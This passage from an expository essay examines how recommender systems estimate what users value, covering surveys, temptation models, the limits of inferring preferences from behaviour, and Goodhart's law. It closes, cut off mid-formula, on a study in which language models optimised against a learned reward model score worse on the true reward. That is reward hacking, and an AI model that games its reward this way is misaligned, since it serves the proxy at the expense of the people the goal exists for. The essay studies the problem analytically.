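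TikTok uses the same kind of correction. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes two surveys, one asking whether viewers liked a video and the other whether it was suitable for the platform. A "survey-submit" model predicts who will answer, and one of its most important inputs is how many surveys the person has submitted before. With the weighting, the satisfaction model's accuracy score rose from 0.742 to 0.766, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that people may answer at random, which these weights do not address.

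Meta says it weights answers to correct for sampling and non-response, but its account doesn't explain how. *Retentive Relevance*, by another group at Meta, gives more detail about a similar survey. The group used age, region, length of membership and past activity to make respondents resemble everyone surveyed, and checked that the remaining differences were small. This is good practice, but two people can match on all these features and still differ in how much they enjoyed the video.

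When a survey appears also affects the answers. Kuaishou shows its questionnaire only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video. Li and colleagues argue that this ensures a meaningful viewing experience. But Kuaishou therefore rarely collects answers about videos people dismiss at once, and its model has to predict those answers from responses to videos people watched for longer. The *Retentive Relevance* survey appears whether or not the person watched the video.

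### Interests are not the same as value

Even if everyone answered honestly, Meta's question would measure whether a video matches someone's interests rather than whether they got anything from it. A keen cyclist might say that another compilation of bicycle crashes matches her interests very well, but that she got nothing from it. She might also be grateful for a clip about recognising a stroke, even though she has never been interested in the subject.

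Meta's survey asks about interests, but Meta describes the model's output as the probability that a user is "satisfied" with a video. Li and colleagues distinguish interest from satisfaction, arguing that questions about interests capture relatively long-term preferences, whereas Kuaishou's question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", captures the immediate experience.

Asking about interests still has an advantage over inferring them from viewing. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a system that lets people review the interests a video recommender has inferred for them. Of the interests people rejected, 41% came from content they had viewed without personal interest, and 29% had been temporary.

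*Retentive Relevance* compared three questions in 18 countries, with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. One was the interest question that Meta uses for Reels. Another asked whether the video was worth the viewer's time, and the third asked how likely the viewer was to return for similar posts. Answers about returning correlated at 0.63 with answers about time well spent and at 0.58 with answers about interests. The questions overlap, but a company that switched from one to another would be changing its objective.

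The difference also depends on the subject. Viewers' intention to return was more closely related to whether the video was worth their time for motivational, educational and do-it-yourself videos, and to whether it matched their interests for videos about celebrities, technology and fashion. A ranking based on interests might therefore suit fashion videos better than repair tutorials.

The researchers then tested which survey answers helped predict whether someone would come back the next day. Without a survey, their model was right 78.0% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83.0%, while the answer about interests raised it only to 78.2% and the answer about time well spent left it at 78.0%. The question about returning asks directly about the behaviour the researchers wanted to predict, so this result does not make it the best measure of value. They also acknowledge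 that their results do not establish any longer-term effect on users.

### When the survey is both the target and the test

Meta tested its Reels model in an experiment with more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of content rules fell by 0.34%. These results are encouraging, but the model is trained to predict survey answers, which are also one of the measures of its success.

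The experiment could have failed, because a model that predicts old answers well may still choose videos that new viewers rate poorly. But if the ratings come from the same question the model was trained on, the experiment cannot reveal a fault in that question. If people say that familiar videos match their interests only because they are familiar, the model will learn to show more familiar videos, and the ratings will rise.

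Ratings can also improve without anyone becoming more satisfied. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) warns that because answers are optional, non-response can bias comparisons even in a randomised experiment. In the earlier example, 3% of satisfied viewers and 1% of dissatisfied viewers answered, so measured satisfaction was 75%. If a new ranking lowers the response rate among dissatisfied viewers to 0.8%, measured satisfaction rises to 79%, although half of the viewers are still dissatisfied.

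Kuaishou also trains its model on satisfaction answers and uses them to evaluate it, counting a higher rate of satisfied answers in a seven-day experiment as a success. For one of its measures, TikTok also uses the survey-submit model to weight both the training data and the experiment's results, so a mistake about who answers would affect both.

Yu and colleagues also look beyond the survey. After TikTok launched the model, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%, while the rate at which survey respondents called videos inappropriate fell by 2.06%. Reports and dislikes are imperfect evidence of value, but users submit them without being asked, so they do not depend on who answers a survey.

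Meta's reported 5.2% rise in total engagement is also surprisingly large. On Kuaishou, time spent in the app rose by 0.3% to 0.4% in the two settings tested. In the *Retentive Relevance* experiment, the like rate rose by about 0.17% and sessions per user by 0.03%. Meta may have measured something different, or the previous Reels system may have left more room for improvement. Meta doesn't define total engagement or give a margin of error.

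### What ties each estimate to value?

In the Twitter model, Milli and colleagues assumed they knew the probability of value after one particular button press. Neither newer system uses such an anchor. YouTube uses the polarity of survey answers and negative feedback to determine which direction on the valence scale is good. Reels uses survey answers as labels, so the wording of the survey question largely determines what the estimate means.

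| | YouTube Shorts | Facebook Reels |
|---|---|---|
| What the model estimates | Consumption and valence, on scales with no natural unit | The probability of a favourable survey answer |
| What the designers choose | Baseline inputs, routing, signal weights and the formula for the score | The question, the cut-off for a favourable answer and the size of the boost |
| What remains unpublished | Exact routing, signal weights, the formula, survey wording and the enjoyment metric | The cut-off, the non-response method, the size of the boost and which question measured success |

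A YouTube valence score of 0.8 does not mean there is an 80% chance that the user values the video. The score can only put videos in order. The Reels estimate is a probability that Meta can check against new survey answers, but it is the probability of a particular answer to a question about interests, not the probability that the user values the video.

The cut-off for a favourable answer on Reels could noticeably change the feed, even for the same viewers with the same opinions. *Retentive Relevance* gives "a moderate amount" as the middle answer to the interest question. If Meta counts that answer as favourable, the model learns to find videos that are at least passably relevant; otherwise it learns to find stronger matches.

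## Can a model separate what users value from what tempts them?

YouTube's consumption factor can be high for videos people are glad they watched, but also for videos they find it hard to stop watching. Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. It fails when people choose things that, on reflection, they don't want.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A well-meaning host might take this as a sign to refill the bowl, which would make matters worse if the guest was hoping someone would take it away. To show that recommenders have this problem even without a profit motive, the paper models a company that wants only to make its users happy but can see only what they do.

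### Two decision systems

In one model, a user goes through a feed one item at a time, and two systems determine whether they continue. System 1 is impulsive and reacts faster. System 2 is reflective, and its preferences count as what the user really wants. With probability $p$, an item appeals to system 1, and the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to continue.

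After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability $q$. Otherwise, it has had enough and gets nothing from the rest of the session. Until system 2 has had enough, each item is worth $\bar v$ on average. Every item also takes time that would have been worth $W$ elsewhere.

A session therefore has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The wanted part lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and each gives a net benefit of $\bar v - W$. The unwanted part lasts as long as system 1 keeps going, which is $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each costs $W$. The expected session length $N$ and utility $U$ are

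$$N = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad U = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

System 2 also decides whether to open the app, anticipating its own lapses. If $U$ would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

Suppose $\bar v = 3$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.8$, and the company gradually makes its content harder to stop watching.

| $p$ | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
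|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sessions nearly triple in length while utility falls by 90%, and then the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only $p$ varies, sessions are longest exactly where utility reaches zero, which here is at $p = 10/11$, with 15 items. A company that tracked session length would see it rise steadily until its most engaged users deleted their accounts.

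Tempting content may also be more enjoyable, so it isn't always bad. If $\bar v$ in this example rises by 0.08 for every 0.1 increase in $p$, utility peaks at 11 when $p = 0.5$, compared with 10 when $p = 0$. As $p$ rises above 0.5, sessions keep getting longer but utility falls.

Long sessions can also be a bad sign when nobody is acting on impulse. Suppose each video takes up time worth 1 to you. If one video worth 11 shows you how to fix a dripping tap, you gain 10 and leave. If the same advice is spread over five videos worth 2 each, you gain only 5, but the company records five times as much engagement.

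Engagement is a reasonable guide if no content is very tempting and all of it is about equally valuable. Suppose $p$ never exceeds 0.1, average values $\bar v$ stay within 0.1 of 3, and the best sessions for users last five items on average. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a bound which implies that choosing the content with the longest sessions then lowers users' utility by at most about 1.3 units out of roughly 10. But a company would need to know $p$ and $\bar v$ to be sure that it was in this situation.

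### Identical sessions, different utility

Session lengths can't tell the company which situation it is in. Consider two apps, both with $\bar v = 3$ and $W = 1$.

| | App A ($p = 0.5$, $q = 0.75$) | App B ($p = 0.75$, $q = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted items | 4 | 2 |
| Unwanted items | 1 | 3 |
| Session length | 5 | 5 |
| Utility | 7 | 1 |

The averages match, and so does the whole distribution of session lengths, because exchanging $p$ and $q$ swaps the random lengths of the two parts without changing their total. Even with a billion sessions, an analyst could not tell from their lengths which app people were glad to have used.

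The model also shows how temptation would distort a value estimate. Let $V = 1$ mean that system 2 still wants to watch. A user who wants to watch always carries on, and one who doesn't carries on with probability $p$. With a prior of 0.5, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(V=1 \mid \text{carries on}) = \frac{1}{1+p}.$$

This is 0.91 when $p = 0.1$ and 0.53 when $p = 0.9$. Carrying on is good evidence of value for a cookery lesson that people find easy to leave, but almost no evidence for a chain of celebrity gossip clips. A model that treats carrying on as equally strong evidence for all content will overrate the gossip.

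Kleinberg and colleagues suggest measuring $p$ by interrupting people. In their model, a suggested break hands control back to system 2. If the two apps paused items at random and every pause had this effect, 60% of the pauses in app B would catch someone who would rather stop, compared with 20% in app A. The comparison assumes that people leave after a break because they have remembered what they want, but some will leave because the interruption annoyed them.

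A survey after each session could also help. With $\bar v = 3$, $q = 0.8$ and $p = 0.9$, their equations give an average utility of 2 for sessions of one item, about 3.7 for sessions of nine, and less than zero for sessions of 22 or more. A company that saw satisfaction rise and then fall with session length could infer that its content was good but hard to stop watching. It would still have to account for users who don't answer the survey.

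### Do people return to what they value?

System 1 keeps people in the app, but in this model system 2 decides whether to open it, so visits should be better evidence of value than time spent. The two apps above illustrate this if people's alternatives vary in quality. A user visits app A only if $W$ is at most 2.4, and app B only if $W$ is at most 1.2. If $W$ is spread evenly between 0.5 and 2.5, 95% of people use app A and 35% use app B, although the sessions look the same.

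Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, use people's returns to the platform to separate utility from engagement. They model the timing of visits with a temporal point process, a statistical model of when events occur. In an earlier model of this kind, from *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), a user's rate of visits rises when the utility of what they last consumed exceeds a certain level and falls when it doesn't.

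Timing can separate value from temptation only if the two affect returns in different ways. One possible assumption is that the pull of a tempting session fades quickly, while a worthwhile one makes people more likely to return for weeks. In a simple version, a session raises the rate of return after $t$ days by

$$a\,e^{-t} + c\,e^{-t/30},$$

where $a$ measures temptation and $c$ measures value. Suppose an evening of clickbait has $a = 0.5$ and $c = 0.02$, and an evening of good documentaries has $a = 0.05$ and $c = 0.1$. After one day the clickbait adds 0.20 to the rate and the documentaries add 0.12, so a company that counted next-day returns would prefer the clickbait. After a week the clickbait adds only 0.016, against 0.079 for the documentaries.

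With enough data, the shape of the curve determines both $a$ and $c$, because the two terms fade at different speeds. If they faded at the same speed, only their sum could be estimated. The identifying assumption is that the slow term represents value, which can't be confirmed from the data. Habit is the obvious way for this assumption to fail. Someone who has opened the same app on every bus journey for three years may get nothing from it, but the value estimated from the slow term would be high. Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit out of their model but acknowledge that it may play a major role in overconsumption.

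Return visits can be misleading in other ways. A parent may check an app every day because the school posts its notices there. Someone who gets a link from a friend can open the app without a system 2 decision, a problem that Kleinberg and colleagues also mention. And some of the most valuable content, such as a video on how to fix a tap, gives people no reason to come back.

A drop in visits is ambiguous too. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* models each user as having a level of interest that extended consumption depletes. Fewer visits could then mean that the recommendations were poor, or that the user has had enough for now and would enjoy them again after a rest.

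### Using ratings to remove temptation

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, consider which items people choose, where Kleinberg and colleagues consider how long they stay. They give each item an enrichment $e$, meaning the benefit a particular user gets from it, and a temptation $\tau$, meaning its immediate appeal to that user. People choose the option with the highest choice score

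$$C = \lambda_C\, e + (1-\lambda_C)\,\tau,$$

and rate what they have consumed according to a feedback score

$$F = \lambda_F\, e + (1-\lambda_F)\,\tau.$$

The identifying assumption is that $\lambda_F > \lambda_C$, so enrichment counts for more when people rate an item than when they choose it. This seems plausible, since rating something usually takes more thought than clicking on it. If the designer knows both scores and both weights, solving the two equations gives

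$$e = \frac{(1-\lambda_C)F - (1-\lambda_F)C}{\lambda_F - \lambda_C}.$$

The formula starts with the rating and subtracts the part that temptation explains. It subtracts the most from items that people eagerly choose but rate only moderately well.

The inequality alone doesn't determine how much to subtract. Suppose $\lambda_C = 0.25$ and a user gives two films the following scores.

| Film | Choice score | Feedback score | Enrichment if $\lambda_F = 0.75$ | Enrichment if $\lambda_F = 1$ |
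|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller | 7 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Documentary | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |

The documentary is the more enriching film if temptation makes up a quarter of the feedback score, but the thriller is more enriching if ratings are free of temptation. Anwar and colleagues estimate these weights and the other unknowns from the data, using further assumptions about how users and items vary.

The method fails if people's ratings are no more reflective than their choices. Someone who rates a thriller while the credits are rolling may still be excited by it. A different problem arises when someone gives a solemn film five stars because it seems like a film they ought to admire, since that rating reflects neither enrichment nor temptation.

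### What would they do instead?

Recommending whatever has the highest enrichment isn't the best policy even if the estimates are right, because people may not choose it. One of the three researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, nearly four hours long, as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The researcher finally watched it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do.

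Anwar and colleagues therefore maximise the enrichment that people actually consume, whether on the platform or elsewhere. They prove that if the platform knows everything except which outside alternative a user has at a given moment, it should recommend the item with the highest value of

$$P(\text{chosen})\,e(\text{item}) + \bigl(1-P(\text{chosen})\bigr)\,e(\text{alternative}).$$

They discuss a user who would otherwise gamble online and a student who should be revising for an exam. The numbers below are invented. Gambling is worth 0 and revision is worth 7, and for simplicity each video has the same chance of being chosen in both cases.

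| Video | Enrichment | Chance of being chosen | Expected enrichment, gambler | Expected enrichment, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical lecture | 8 | 10% | 0.8 | 7.1 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 60% | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| Cat video | 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 1.6 |

The popular science show is best for the gambler, and even the cat video is better than the lecture because it keeps the user away from the casino. The lecture is best for the student because she will probably ignore it and go back to studying. A company that followed this policy would sometimes recommend things in the hope that the user would stop watching.

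Extra recommendations can also do harm, because a tempting option may draw people away from a better one. Kleinberg and colleagues find a similar effect when a page offers several videos at once. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of attracting system 1, a page of ten will attract it 89% of the time. The number of options that maximises engagement is usually higher than the number that is best for the user.

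In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, the policy gave users more enrichment than ranking by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. This held even when the policy had to estimate its inputs from past choices and ratings. But the simulated users behaved as the model assumes, so the simulations can't show whether real people do.

The test with real data has a similar limitation. The MovieLens dataset contains 32 million film ratings but no record of which films people were offered, so Anwar and colleagues generated the missing choices and assumed that the ratings were free of temptation. They fitted their model, treated the result as the truth and simulated how people would respond to each policy. The gain shows what the policy could achieve if the model were right. Anwar and colleagues add that the approach suits YouTube and Netflix better than social feeds, where people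 consume a post almost as soon as they see it.

Maximizing utility also requires knowing how much people gain, which is hard to learn from clicks even when nobody is tempted. Suppose a feed has one free slot. A popular clip would get a click from 20% of users and is worth 1 to each of them. A woodworking video would get a click from only 3%, but it is worth 10 to each. The clip would get more clicks, but the woodworking video would provide more utility per user (0.3 versus 0.2). If the woodworking video were worth 5 instead, the clip would also provide more utility, but the click logs would be the same.

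### Why more behaviour doesn't solve the problem

A company can't, in general, avoid these assumptions by collecting every kind of behaviour and letting a powerful model find the preferences that explain it best. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

They describe a person with a reward function $R$, which assigns a number to every action in every situation for how much the person wants it. A planner $f$, which contains all of the person's rationality, biases and weaknesses, turns those wants into behaviour $\pi = f(R)$. An observer who sees $\pi$ has to infer both $f$ and $R$.

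Imagine a man who watches poker videos every night until two. A friend might say that he enjoys the first hour and then can't stop. But other explanations predict the same behaviour:

- He wants to do exactly what he does, and he always does what he wants.
- He wants the opposite of everything he does, and he always does what he wants least.
- He wants nothing in particular, and he would behave this way whatever he wanted.

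Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour, since a planner can ignore the reward function it is given. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Any policy the observer adopts on the person's behalf is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function consistent with the behaviour.

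When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation that reproduces the man's behaviour must contain enough information to generate that behaviour. The explanation "he wants exactly what he does" adds only a few lines to this minimum, so it is close to the simplest possible.

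The principle can't even rule out that he wants the opposite of what his friend thinks he wants. Reversing both his wants and the way he acts on them leaves his behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program. This is similar to label swapping in models with hidden classes. These proofs hold for any programming language that can express such basic operations briefly.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the friend's explanation is more complicated than the strange ones, because a full account of human weakness needs a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A program that described people's real preferences would have to include the size of every such bias.

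### Which assumptions would be enough?

The damage from this result is limited because nobody has to infer preferences from behaviour and simplicity alone. People judge what others want all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about preferences and rationality that they didn't learn from observation. They hope that a few of these "normative assumptions", combined with enough data, would be sufficient to infer preferences.

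Recommender designers already use such assumptions. Milli and colleagues assumed that nobody presses "See less often" on a notification they value. Interpreting surveys also requires such an assumption, because answering a question is also a behaviour. Someone with a perverse planner could tick "satisfied" after every video they hated. We can reasonably dismiss that possibility only because we assume that most people try to answer truthfully.

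Researchers can also assume that people have particular biases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work that infers people's preferences together with their tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. This approach can correct only for the biases that researchers include in the model. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a wrong model of human preferences can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

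Writing later with Jens Ludwig, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan argue in the subtitle of *The Inversion Problem* (2024) that algorithms should infer mental states and not just predict behaviour. Lerman summarises the problem as having to infer hidden mental states from behaviour that reflects them imperfectly. Better prediction doesn't solve this, because a perfect forecast of session lengths would be the same for apps A and B, although one gives its users seven times as much utility as the other.

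To infer what users value from their behaviour, a designer needs a theory of how mental states produce that behaviour. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) distinguishes forward models, which predict what people will do given their preferences, from inverse models, which infer needs and desires from behaviour. It suggests that engineers learn from research on how people understand each other's mental states. It also notes that people complicate this inference by changing their behaviour according to how they think a system works. For example, someone may enjoy a video about a celebrity divorce but not click "like" for fear of being shown more like it.

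The case for modelling mental states is compatible with the impossibility result. Behaviour alone can't supply the missing assumptions, so they have to come from psychology, and the estimates will only be as good as that psychology. Consider an insomniac who puts on dull videos to help her fall asleep. She rarely gives them a like or reaches the end, and she would resent being woken by a suggested break. She comes back every night, which could be habit, and she might give the videos two stars if asked. They may still be the most useful thing on her phone, but a model that includes only impulse and reflection can't represent why.

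## Why can an estimate that is right on average fail when it is optimised?

Suppose a company has overcome these difficulties and knows exactly how often its users value the posts they reply to. Using that knowledge to rank posts could still make its feed worse. In this invented example, the old feed showed two kinds of posts.

| | Friends' posts | Argumentative posts |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | 1,000 | 120 |
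| Received a reply | 200 | 60 |
| Valued, with a reply | 190 | 18 |
| Valued, without a reply | 320 | 24 |
| Share of all posts valued | 0.51 | 0.35 |

In both groups, users valued 40% of the posts they didn't reply to. But they valued 95% of the friends' posts they replied to and only 30% of the argumentative ones. The company pools the data and finds that users valued 208 of the 260 posts they replied to, so its value estimate is 0.8 for a post with a reply and 0.4 for a post without one. It scores a new post by averaging these two numbers, weighted by the predicted chance of a reply. Friends' posts have a 20% chance and score 0.48. Argumentative posts have a 50% chance and score 0.60.

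Across the old feed, the average estimate and the true share of valued posts are both 0.493. But a feed of only argumentative posts would raise the average estimate to 0.60 and lower the true share to 0.35. Each percentage point of the feed that moves from friends' posts to argumentative ones, starting with the first, raises the average estimate by 0.0012 and lowers the true share by 0.0016.

The score is 0.03 too low for friends' posts and 0.25 too high for argumentative ones. These errors cancelled out in the old feed because it contained over eight times as many friends' posts as argumentative ones. Ranking by the score favours posts whose scores are too high, so the errors no longer cancel. The company wrongly assumed that a reply means the same thing for every post.

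### Does selection pick out the luckiest errors?

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways optimisation can break the link between a measure and a goal. Three of them, called regressional, extremal and causal, can occur even if nobody tries to game the measure.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of random noise. Suppose a company tests 100 kinds of posts, and users value exactly half of the posts of each kind. If each measurement has a standard error of 5 percentage points, the highest of the 100 results will typically be about 63%. A company that filled its feed with that kind of post would expect users to value 63% of the feed, but they would value only 50%.

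The remedy is to shrink each result towards the average. If true values and noise both follow a normal distribution, with means $\mu$ and zero, a formula in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gives the expected goal $G$ after a measurement $m$:

$$E[G \mid M=m] = \mu + (m-\mu)\,\frac{\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(G)+\text{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

In the example, every kind of post has the same true value, so $\text{Var}(G)$ is zero and the corrected estimate is 0.5. If true values varied as much as the noise, the correction would shrink a result of 0.63 to 0.565.

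*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule does the shrinking. A correct value estimate needs no further correction. If $s = P(V=1 \mid x)$, where $x$ is everything the company knows before showing an item, then averaging over all the items with the same score gives

$$E[V \mid s] = E\bigl[E[V \mid x] \mid s\bigr] = s.$$

Users will therefore value 90% of the items that score 0.9, even if the company picked those items from a million candidates. Spread-out scores help if they are correct. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) shows that more informative probabilities never reduce the expected payoff of someone who makes the best use of them.

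Manheim and Garrabrant say that regressional Goodhart cannot be avoided, and this is still true in the sense that a company with imperfect information will overlook some items that users would have valued more. Overlooking them is a missed opportunity, but it doesn't make the feed worse than before.

The serious risk is that the model is wrong. In the two-group example, the estimates are correct for each behaviour but not for each score, since users value only 35% of the posts that score 0.60.

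A score can even be right on average at every level on the old feed and become too high later. Suppose half the posts that score 0.7 are recipes, which users value 90% of the time, and half are gossip, which they value 50% of the time. If another part of the system starts to supply more gossip, users will value fewer than 70% of the posts that score 0.7.

### Outside the range of the old data

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads to cases unlike those from which the company learned how its measure relates to its goal. One reason is that the model may be too simple. Suppose the share of users who value a headline depends on its emotional intensity $e$, on a scale from 0 to 5, as

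$$0.40 + 0.10\,e - 0.02\,e^2.$$

If the old feed contained only headlines with intensities between 0 and 1, where the true value rises from 0.40 to 0.48, a straight line would fit the data well. At an intensity of 5, the line predicts 0.80, but the true value is 0.40, the same as for the dullest headline.

The relationship can also change past a certain point. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds faster than they were designed for. About one post in nine in the old feed was argumentative. Users might enjoy an occasional quarrel but tire of them by the fortieth, so a feed of nothing else could be worth even less than 0.35.

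Causal Goodhart occurs when the company changes the process that links value to behaviour. If an app opens the reply box under every post, people will write more replies without valuing the posts more. A company could also send posts on Saturday mornings, when people have time to reply and to enjoy what they read. This might well raise the true value, but replies would then be weaker evidence of it, because free time would vary less between readers.

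The two-group example is close to what Manheim and Garrabrant call an ignored shared cause. The kind of post affects both the chance of a reply and the chance that users value the post, but the company treats the resulting link between the two as fixed. The example does not involve causal Goodhart, because the company only chooses among existing posts.

### What the score leaves out

An objective can be accurate about everything it includes and still do harm because of what it omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of these four quantities, and because attention is limited, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement quality.

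Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts attention towards the two it measures, the total first rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement quality are at 7.07 and the other two are at zero. The objective, which counts only revenue and engagement quality, rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1. A company that tested only the early changes would correctly conclude that they raised the total.

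Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under certain conditions, optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes total value below any given level. For this to hold, any large enough change to the world must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. The probability that a user values a post cannot fall below zero, so the prediction of unlimited loss doesn't apply to it. But this lower bound doesn't limit losses in anything $V$ leaves out, such as sleep.

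An estimate may also leave out how strongly a user prefers an item. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that offers two items at a time. Everyone moderately likes popular items, while niche items appeal strongly to a few users and put off the rest. If those few users are rare enough, the platform maximises engagement by never showing a niche item. Another policy first offers one item of each kind, then drops the niche one if the user's choices suggest they aren't interested. For a platform that gives considerable weight to the future, this policy raises users' utility by 53.4% and lowers engagement by only 0.12%.

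Nearly all of that gain goes to the minority. If 1% of users love niche items, the model values such an item at 99 for them, compared with 1 for a popular item. The result therefore depends on very strong preferences, though a binary $V$ could not capture such preferences at all.

An objective that includes every attribute can still lead to a bad outcome if its weights are wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers outcomes where no attribute can improve without another getting worse. For any such outcome that people would regard as bad, some objective that rewards every attribute leads close to it. In the four-attribute example, an objective with a weight of 1 on revenue and 0.1 on each of the others ends with a total value of 12.8, lower than the 14.1 that results from leaving out diversity and well-being altogether.

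Small errors matter most when an objective rewards a step towards the goal as well as the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an abstract example that is easy to adapt to a job site. Suppose the site's objective counts a new job as worth 20 and the opening of a promising advert as worth 1. Someone who finds a job stays away for what would have been a thousand visits, so helping people find jobs scores about 0.02 per visit, while keeping them looking at adverts scores 1 per visit.

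### Would a score between 0 and 1 be safer?

Some alarming results about Goodhart's law concern heavy-tailed errors, where very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study a measure equal to the goal plus an independent error. In several of their cases, the goal is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

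If the chance of a large error falls exponentially with the error's size, stricter selection raises the average goal value of the selected items up to a plateau. If it falls more slowly, as a power of the error's size, that average rises and then drops back to the average for all items. At that point, the items with the highest measurements rank highest because of their errors. As a rough guide for such cases, El-Mhamdi and Hoang advise against selecting fewer than the top 49% of items when the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. When goal and error are both normally distributed, by contrast, the measure loses its usefulness extremely slowly.

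El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results concern a measure with no upper limit, whereas a value estimate cannot exceed 1. This limit offers less protection than it seems to, because a ranking depends only on the order of the scores. A function like the $\sigma$ that YouTube applies to valence squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 without changing that order, so the system selects the same items and their average value stays the same. The results about the average goal therefore still apply whenever a heavy-tailed number underlies the bounded score, but the results about correlations do not, because squeezing the scores changes the correlation.

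There is also a limit to the harm that independent errors can do. For any threshold $m$, the chance of selecting an item with true value $g$ is

$$P(M \ge m \mid G=g) = P(\text{error} \ge m-g),$$

which never falls as $g$ rises. Better items are always at least as likely to pass the threshold, so the selected items can't be worse on average than a random choice. For a ranking to do worse than chance, as the argumentative feed does, the errors must be related to value in such a way that the score overrates bad items more than good ones.

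In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) allow the error to be related to the goal. If both are normally distributed and the error varies less than the goal, stricter selection keeps improving the goal, whatever the correlation between them. The two-group example does not meet the corresponding condition, because the error differs by 0.28 between the groups and value by only 0.16. In another of their cases, the errors have a heavy tail and the worst items tend to have the largest errors. Selection then drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the tail is lighter. A designer therefore cannot judge how much harm to expect from the heaviness of the tail alone.

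Cross and colleagues obtain their most relevant results for goals and scores that both lie between 0 and 1. Suppose none of a million posts is perfect, and a score is exactly right for all of them except the worst, which it gives a 1. A system that shows only the highest-scoring post will show the worst one. As Cross and colleagues acknowledge, this proves that such a score exists, not that training is likely to produce it. Feeds also show more than one post. If the score is wrong about 1% of posts and the feed shows the top 5%, at most a fifth of the feed can be wrongly scored posts, but if the feed shows only the top 1%, all of it can be.

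A plausible error in measuring satisfaction can lead to a setting that is far from the best, as a simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows. They compared 100,000 settings of a recommender algorithm that adjusts its content in response to a user's feedback. Their measure of satisfaction used the user's correct original taste but underestimated how far past content shifts it. Measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 across the settings, yet the setting with the highest measured satisfaction had a true score of only 986, while another setting scored 56,539.

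That result depends heavily on the formula for satisfaction, which gives 100,000 points for content that matches the user's current taste exactly and about 100 points for content that misses it by 0.1. Few people are that sensitive to small mismatches, and if the formula had fallen more gradually, the same mistake would have reduced satisfaction much less.

### What happened when researchers optimised a learned reward

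Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation directly, using language models from the GPT-3 series. Developers often train language models with a reward model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements of up to 90,000 pairs of responses, optimised a language model against the smaller models, and tracked how the gold model scored its responses.

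They optimised the small model's score in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score, much as a ranker picks from a list of candidates. Reinforcement learning trains the language model itself to produce responses that score higher. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the small model's score kept rising.

For best-of-$n$, the gold score followed the formula

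$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

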